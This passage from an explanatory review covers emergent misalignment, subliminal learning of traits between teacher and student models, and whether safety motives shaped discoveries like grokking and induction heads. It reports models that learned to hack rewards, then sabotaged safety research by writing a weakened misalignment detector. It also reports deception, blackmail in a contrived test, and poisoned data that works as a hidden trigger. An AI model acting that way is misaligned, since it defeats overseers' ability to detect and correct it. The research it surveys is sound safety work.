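According to the persona explanation, a language model learns to represent many kinds of writer, because knowing who is writing helps it predict text. Fine-tuning examples act as evidence about which writer to imitate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the assistant being malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to slip in a security flaw. Three such examples make the odds even, and two more make them 100 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asks for the flaw, a well-meaning assistant is just as likely to supply it, so the odds do not change. This explanation predicts that the model already represents a malicious writer before fine-tuning. Blocking that representation should prevent the broad change, activating it should be enough to cause the change, and bad examples from different subjects should reinforce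 one another.

Another explanation is that the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. "Write insecure code" and "be harmful" both fit the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution much more easily, judged by measures of efficiency and stability. This resembles the explanation of grokking in which training comes to favour the more efficient of two circuits. If this is right, ordinary training will keep arriving at broad misalignment by different routes, and a narrow solution will need some extra pressure.

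Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The differences shrank as they evaluated more answers, so no schedule clearly avoided broad misalignment. This fits the prediction but is a weak test, since all the runs may have reached the same solution.

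The breadth could also be a by-product of running many behaviours through the same weights. A training step changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the training loss and η the learning rate. If s is the gradient of the score for a harmful answer to some unrelated question, that score changes by about

−η g · s

Whenever g · s is negative, learning to write insecure code also makes the harmful answer more likely. On this account, misalignment should vary across questions and be strongest on those whose gradients overlap most with the gradients of the training data. Blocking one small subspace should not prevent it, and spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects should not strengthen it.

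These explanations are partly compatible. For instance, a ready-made persona could be the reason why the broad solution is easy to learn.

### OpenAI's persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the effect is not limited to training on code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects caused more misalignment than fine-tuning it on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect is not simply the loss of earlier safety training.

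The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the team took the result as a sign that the training draws on something the model already represents. Some of the resulting models produced written reasoning that referred to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

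To find this representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries. They measured each entry's activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 entries whose activity had increased most, and added the direction of each one to the original model's activations. The entry with the strongest effect on misalignment, which the team called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models.

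This entry's activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in every subject examined. It also gave an early warning, becoming clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which suggests that a model might have learned such a character from stories like these.

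Steering is good evidence that these features affect behaviour, but both teams chose their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. A harder test is to identify the structure in advance and then see whether fine-tuning depends on it.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Nadaf attempted this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same answers through the unmodified model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces, and Nadaf combined them into a shared one.

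To remove a subspace, you subtract the part of each activation that lies in it. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the activation h becomes

h − UUᵀh

Nadaf did this on every pass through the model during fine-tuning, so that training could not use the subspace. Other experiments added the subspace to the untouched model's activations or removed it from the weight gradient instead.

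| Intervention | Broad misalignment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | None with a random direction added |
| Remove it from the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

The first two results support the persona explanation. Blocking a few directions chosen beforehand was enough to stop misalignment, which is hard to explain if misalignment spreads through many incidental overlaps. The gradient result suggests that the weight changes responsible for misalignment lie in other directions, even though their effect passes through the subspace. However, the gradient experiments also trained fewer of the model's matrices than the activation experiments did, so the kind of removal is not the only difference between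 them.

The rate of zero may have a less interesting explanation. Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, with the score for that task falling from 0.902 to zero, so the model had nothing to generalize. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, and Nadaf's measurements cannot rule this out. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, 36% of the misalignment disappeared, so either the trained model had other ways to express it or the later removal was less effective.

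Other measurements from the same model give the by-product explanation some support. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. Harmless chat data pushed the model slightly harder in that direction than either. Much of this early push is therefore unrelated to bad intent.

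Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers more than merging four separately trained models did, as the persona explanation predicts. But merging had the larger effect when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers. In free-form answers, the four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-subject models 15.4% on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

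Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code did not reproduce the original control result either. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The subspace experiments are the best causal evidence for the persona explanation so far, but they come from one model, whose behaviour did not show the original contrast between the two datasets.

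### Uneven effects across questions

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to prompts that were further from the fine-tuning data. They took 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and measured how far each prompt's activation vector in the original model was from the average for the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil character, because that change should show up more or less everywhere.

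The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the directions in activation space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. If the two kinds of training had shared a direction, removing it should have lowered the rate.

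They conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data rather than a change of persona, partly because models instructed to be evil did not show the same relation to distance, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo the evil instruction and the fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation. In three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

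The distance result rules out a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but not one that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found behaviour of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to fill in a code template. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. It behaved normally on general questions, but gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry.

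Some of the unevenness comes from the model rather than the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20–50% of the variation. Some of the rest must come from the data, since the same model fine-tuned on different subjects goes wrong on different questions.

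### What a misalignment rate measures

The gap between 20% and 6% in the original experiment shows how much the measured misalignment rate depends on the choice of questions. It also depends on the scoring rules. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 12 are coherent but misaligned. The misalignment rate is 12% of all answers or 20% of the coherent ones. Li and colleagues use the first method in some experiments, while Dubiński and colleagues discard incoherent answers before calculating the rate. Definitions of misalignment also differ. Wang and colleagues do not count a wish for more power as misaligned unless the answer is also malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical.

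The judges are far from perfect. Li and colleagues checked 200 of their automated scores against human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.60. A judge can also misclassify a loss of ability as misalignment, because a less capable model may give dangerous advice without any shift in character. These problems make it hard to compare studies or interpret a failure to replicate. Nadaf cites research by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across open-weight models.

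In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to make measurements of emergent misalignment comparable. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out any item from the same field as the fine-tuning data and tracked general ability separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and the control models showed almost no misalignment.

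Models with nearly the same score on the original eight questions often had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, though Wang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. Of the persona features Wang and colleagues studied, the toxic persona led models to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors. Another feature, related to sarcasm, could produce factual errors. If personas explain emergent misalignment, there must be several of them, and the training data influence which ones a model adopts.

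### Misalignment from learned reward hacking

All the bad examples so far were artificial. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether a model that learns to cheat during reinforcement learning also becomes broadly misaligned. The researchers used real coding environments from the development of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, and the model had hints about how to exploit them. After it learned to cheat, it reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, as The Decoder reports in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

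After standard training with human feedback, the model seemed aligned in conversation but remained misaligned in programming tasks, much like the models that Dubiński and colleagues later studied. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broad misalignment. Like the security-course control, this method works by giving the bad behaviour an innocent explanation.

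In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail them. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but with inoculation prompts it stayed close to the level of models that had never cheated.

Jose and Stastny then tried giving the model the innocent explanation before the training began, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model endorsed this view when questioned and kept to it in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the model that had not seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The model's stated view of reward hacking was therefore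 a poor guide to how learning to cheat would generalize. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character instead of replacing it.

Inoculation prompting also has limits. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can become a trigger for misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under such a prompt. When the prompt appeared again, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had been trained on answers it wrote itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's answers.

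Whether a study finds broad misalignment also depends on the test it uses. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. But the model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so a study that used only the standard questions from that test would have reported no effect.

### What a fine-tuning example teaches

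How broadly a fine-tuning example changes a model's behavior depends on what the model already represents, the request paired with the answer, and the rest of the dataset. This applies to good examples as well as bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model made misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, cut them to 0.5%.

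However, adding harmless data does not always help. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of reward hacking that all carried an inoculation prompt. Its misalignment rate was about 7%, the same as before training. When they added clean examples until only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 16%, which no one could have predicted by checking each example separately. Their explanation is that when every example contains both the task and the prompt, training can link the cheating to the task. Clean examples of similar tasks without the prompt break that link, so the model ties the cheating to the prompt, which then works as a trigger.

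Removing suspicious examples can also fail. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) at Google DeepMind studied unwanted traits in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from another model, which had written the answers used for fine-tuning. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the data did not remove the traits, but keeping those prompts and having a different model answer them did. One possible cause they consider is subliminal learning, through which misalignment can pass from one model to another even in sequences of numbers.

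## Subliminal learning: traits passed through unrelated data

Subliminal learning carries a trait from one model to another, unlike emergent misalignment, which spreads across subjects within one model. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. In their main experiment, one language model passed a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers.

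### The number experiment

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated it in these steps:

1. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might answer "654, 823, 571, 298, 436".
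3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining prompts and answers, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions.

After this training, the student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). In a replication with a newer Qwen model, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*) asked models which animal they loved. The original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, and students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%.

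Training on any numbers could change a model's favourite animal, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference being tested. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the control students lost about as much general language ability as the other students but did not acquire the preference.

Amjith and colleagues added a control in which the teacher was told to hate cats. Its students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as the students of the cat-loving teacher. The students had mostly picked up the topic of cats. The effect varies between traits, however. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

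The effect also works through code and written reasoning. Researchers have transmitted traits including sycophancy, answering in a particular language, and emergent misalignment.

### How much the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and concluded that teacher and student must share a starting model. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open Pythia models, some of which had the same random weights before pretraining and some of which were trained on the same text in the same order. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical gain among those students.

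| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Traits can therefore transfer between different models, but much more weakly. Feng and colleagues saw the same gap in larger models. They trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. Before training, the Llama model never named a cat in 1,000 answers. Afterward, it named a cat in a few percent of answers, compared with 57–80% for a Qwen student trained on the same data.

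### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss L, such as one that is low for models that like owls. The student then takes one small gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on any set of inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step cannot raise L.

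The proof is short if the student minimizes squared error. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, and the student's gradient step with learning rate η is

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

The overlap between the two steps is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction, and that direction is the one that lowers L.

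For example, suppose a network has two weights, both zero at the start, and one output, w₁ + 2w₂. If training moves the teacher's weights to (0.3, 0.1), its output becomes 0.5. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher did, so its output is 0 and imitating the teacher moves its weights in the direction (0.5, 1). The dot product of this direction with the teacher's change is 0.25. If the student had instead started with other weights and an output of 0.9, it would have to lower its output to match the teacher, so its weights would move in the direction (−0.4, −0.8). The dot product would then be −0.2, which means that imitating the teacher would move this student's weights partly against the teacher's change.

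The theorem allows the overlap to be zero or too small to notice. It also covers only a single training step, while real training takes many. It does not directly apply to the owl experiment, which changes only the teacher's prompt and not its weights.

### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a setting closer to the theorem, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher is trained on labelled digits through the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and is trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits even though its training includes no digit images or labels.

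Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this with 100 random seeds. The students' accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% and averaged 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The extra outputs have their own final weights but share the earlier layers with the digit outputs. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, showed that the transfer happens entirely through those shared layers.

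Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's one-step argument holds over a whole training run. The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit classification in 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When they removed that small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism causes the transfer in this network.

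The mechanism has limits even in small networks. Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that transfer weakens once the teacher's weights have moved far from the shared start. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had students match only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion.

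### What the numbers carry

Sampling itself puts a signal in the data. The teacher writes its numbers under the owl prompt, so on average they are at least as likely with that prompt as without it. Syla and Li (2026) explain in their lecture notes in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* how such weak correlations add up over a dataset. If the prompt made a typical sequence 1% more likely (an invented figure), 10,000 sequences together would be about 10⁴³ times as likely. Fine-tuning can therefore fit the data better by making the student behave as if it had the prompt. Researchers have proposed several explanations of where this signal is and how the student learns it.

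Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that subliminal learning works through entangled tokens. A model has more tokens than residual stream dimensions, so it cannot adjust every token's score independently. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls. But entanglement cannot be the whole explanation, because Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that student models still acquired the trait when the training data excluded entangled tokens.

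Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal in divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. After "412, 533", for instance, an owl-loving teacher might continue with 654 and a cat-loving one with 655. When they masked these tokens out of the student's loss, most of the transfer disappeared. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this with a different method, ranking tokens by their estimated influence on the trait. Training on the top 10% did not pass on the trait if that selection left out divergence tokens. The pattern was weaker in OLMo, another open model.

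In small models, much of the signal may just be how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, preserving only those frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo.

Neither kind of token explains how training on numbers gives a student a preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the numbers. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the data, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half of the trait.

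Blank and colleagues also used the vectors to predict which traits would transfer. For four animals, including rabbits and frogs, the vectors had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B's stated preference, and preferences for those animals did not transfer. Feng and colleagues later got preferences for rabbits and frogs to transfer strongly in the same model by changing the training settings, so the prediction does not hold under all settings.

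A single steering vector also seems too simple to explain how skills transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then fine-tuned students on its answers to unrelated requests. The students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while the best steering vector the team found reached 48.8%.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

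Nief and colleagues made the strongest challenge to the effect's importance, arguing that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA. The rank of a LoRA correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change a weight matrix. With 10,000 training examples, transfer increased with rank up to a peak, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and then fell. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three open models.

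The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt states that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The original model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. These are the rates for students of a wolf-loving teacher at rank 32:

| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
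| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The table is best read down the columns, because the test prompt itself affects the answers. In each column, the student trained with that prompt has the highest rate. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Switching on the LoRA correction at that token alone recovered most of the transfer for cats and eagles.

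In response to the claim about rank, Feng and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank increased from 1. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named a cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also passed on the trait when the data contained 500,000 different examples for cats, or a million for dogs. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect.

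Other results suggest that the effect is not a LoRA artifact. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia with full fine-tuning. So did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), using a teacher steered by a vector added to its activations rather than by a prompt. The digit classifier does not use LoRA, and the theorem does not assume it. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results are not evidence either way, because OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service works.

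A narrower version of the challenge still holds. With the modest datasets used in most experiments, LoRA makes transfer from a prompted teacher far stronger. The dependence on prompts also still holds, because Feng and colleagues didn't test it; they used the same default prompt in training and testing. They also reported results for each rank at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which the model best predicted unseen number sequences, which is closer to what a developer would do, preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

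Feng and colleagues hypothesize that a low rank or a large dataset makes the numbers harder to memorize, which should favour learning the teacher's trait instead. This resembles the efficiency account of grokking, with the trait in place of the general algorithm. The hypothesis fits the digit classifier, where very low ranks did worse, if recognizing ten digits takes a more complex change to the model than liking cats.

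### What distillation research already knew

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs is called distillation, and the standard reference is a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Researchers in that field already knew that a teacher's outputs carry more information than the labels alone. If a teacher sees a handwritten 7 and assigns a probability of 0.9 to "7" and most of the rest to "1", the student learns that this 7 looks a little like a 1, which it could not learn from the label "7" alone.

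In ordinary distillation, though, the extra information is about the task, so it helps students with quite different starting weights. In the owl experiment, the student sees only sampled numbers, without probabilities, and learns something unrelated to numbers. The strong dependence on a shared starting model is also new.

Subliminal learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary distillation when the student sees the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues trained students this way on ordinary text that did not mention the target animal. Words related to that animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When the team removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not vanish. Much of the transfer was therefore ordinary distillation of a preference visible in the probabilities.

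Training on a teacher's probabilities can also pass on traits that training on its sampled text does not. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained students on the teacher's word lists and answers, which were unrelated to that network. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, their predictions explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. When students learned from the sampled words, their predictions explained none of the variance, although they picked up the format of the answers.

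## Did the safety question decide what was found?

Ordinary distillation research came close to finding subliminal learning, and most of the other results also resemble work done outside AI safety. Judging how much the safety motive contributed therefore requires checking a paper's stated aims, who did the work, and whether anyone else was already asking the same question.

### The reasons researchers gave

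Olsson and colleagues gave two safety reasons for studying induction heads. The first was that some abilities appear suddenly during training, so "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly", and the formation of induction heads was a sudden change that they could examine closely. The second was a concern about in-context learning. Some safety researchers worry that a model could learn or optimize for something while it runs, with no change to its weights, and the team wrote that in-context learning "would be an obvious future mechanism for such hidden optimization".

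Nanda and colleagues pointed to experiments in which a model with only 30% more weights could show "emergent reward hacking". Gao and colleagues wrote that better theoretical models of Goodhart's law "could be critical for avoiding dangerous misalignment of future AI systems".

The link to safety is less direct in the other cases. Elhage and colleagues began studying superposition to understand why some neurons have a clear meaning, partly for safety reasons. Power and colleagues presented grokking as a way to study generalization and gave no safety aim, so only the later reverse engineering of grokking passes this check.

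Curiosity also motivated the researchers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Nanda was "fascinated" by grokking and found it annoying that neural networks work so well without anyone knowing why. Elhage and colleagues found their toy models "surprisingly interesting in their own right" and compared one effect to the fractional quantum Hall effect in physics.

### A small circle of people

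In 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out a research agenda for AI safety. Four of them later helped write papers on the results covered here. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both the induction heads and superposition papers, Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the paper on reverse engineering grokking, and John Schulman co-wrote the one on overoptimization. A fifth, Paul Christiano, was the first author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences.

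Nanda co-wrote the induction heads paper before he studied grokking. He thanked Anthropic's interpretability team, and Olah in particular, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". His team also drew heavily on the methods Anthropic had developed for transformers.

These results easily pass the second check, but they are weaker evidence that starting from a safety worry helps, because the groups behind them overlap. One circle of researchers shared the worry, the methods and in some cases an employer, and any of these could explain their success. It would be good evidence if four unconnected groups had each started from a safety worry and found something important.

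### Who else was asking

Elhage and colleagues wrote that "feature superposition isn't a novel idea". Earlier interpretability papers had considered it, mathematicians had long studied the related problem of compressed sensing, and neuroscientists had described codes in which many cells jointly represent something. Language researchers had for years treated properties of words as directions in vector space. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe list research on sparse coding of language from 2018 onwards, well before safety researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models.

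Elhage and colleagues added an unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a trained network and a theory of when it happens. Their smallest networks were tiny, so a lack of computing power can't explain why they knew of no earlier demonstration. It seems more likely that few people cared enough about the answer to build a network just to get it. This supports the view that motive mattered, although the motive was wanting to interpret networks, which people can have without worrying about safety.

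**Induction heads.** By 2019, language researchers had linked attention heads to syntax using correlations and interventions. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the induction heads research with going further by explaining how a pair of heads work together instead of describing heads one at a time. They add that the discovery excited academics in the field, though its goals and methods continued their existing work.

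An OpenAI team discovered grokking by accident. One member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and in the meantime the network became accurate on unseen data. The team also noticed that the network's representations of the numbers formed a circle when projected onto two dimensions, a major clue to the algorithm that Nanda later worked out.

The idea of gradual progress behind a sudden jump also came from elsewhere. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (July 2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied networks that read a random string of bits and have to report whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions is odd or even. With 3 hidden positions out of 50, there are 19,600 possible sets, and guessing two of the three correctly gives no better accuracy than chance. Most of the networks they tried showed almost no progress for a long time and then improved quickly.

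Barak and colleagues proved that, for certain networks, training steadily strengthens the right positions while the error rate barely moves. If training were a random search, some runs should succeed almost at once, but none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues came to this through the theory of computation and stated no safety aim in their introduction. Nanda and colleagues took the term "progress measure" from them, after Steinhardt suggested using it to frame the grokking results. Their new contribution was finding such measures by reverse engineering a trained network.

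Gromov, a physicist at Meta AI and the University of Maryland, also solved modular addition, without a stated safety aim. His paper *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives weights that do the task in a two-layer network with no attention. Each neuron adds two cosines, one for each input, and squares the result. The square contains a wave that depends on the sum of the inputs, along with several unwanted waves. Gromov chose the phases so that only the useful wave lines up across neurons and the rest nearly cancel. He then showed that ordinary training finds almost the same weights.

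His paper came out in the same month as Nanda's, but it may not be an independent discovery, because it cites an earlier blog post that had reverse engineered modular addition in a transformer. The paper still shows that the problem appealed to a physicist who wanted a solvable example of how networks learn.

Aouad and colleagues trace the concern about misspecified objectives to Norbert Wiener in 1960. Gao and colleagues cited a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that reported curves very similar to their own in toy environments. To measure overoptimization in language models without human judges, researchers needed a large reward model trained on human preferences and a set of GPT-3 models to optimize. Few people outside OpenAI had both in 2022, so access to these models explains Gao and colleagues' result about as well as the safety motive does.

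Emergent misalignment was another accidental discovery, but noticing it required an unusual test. A developer who fine-tunes a model to write code will normally check its code, not its opinions on unrelated subjects such as dictators. Finding subliminal learning also required testing for something that seemed unrelated to the training data. People had trained student models on teacher models' outputs for years, but usually to teach the student the teacher's task, so they had little reason to check whether lists of numbers could pass on a preference for owls.

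### The argument that the motive matters

Most machine learning research aims at better performance, so a project can stop when performance is good. A safety researcher often has a reason to continue, because a model might behave well only while people are watching, and good outputs don't show what it is computing. It therefore makes sense to take apart a network that already gets every answer right, even on a task like adding numbers modulo 113, where nobody needed a better method.

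The same worry changes what people test after training. Developers measure the skill they tried to teach, and perhaps a few general abilities they don't want to lose. Someone worried about unintended changes will ask the model about unrelated subjects, and emergent misalignment appears in those answers.

The safety question also changes how far people push optimization. A company that uses a reward model wants to know where quality peaks so that it can stop there. Gao and colleagues also measured the decline after the peak. Someone would probably have measured the early part of their curve anyway because it is commercially useful, but the far end mainly interests people who expect future systems to optimize harder than current ones.

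### The argument that curiosity would have been enough

The opposing argument is that the same people, with the same tools and computing power, would have made these discoveries out of curiosity. Grokking best supports this argument. It was discovered through a forgotten training run, and theorists and a physicist were soon working on closely related questions.

The label "safety" may also say more about the researchers than the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe make this point about the word "mechanistic", which they find people using in four ways:

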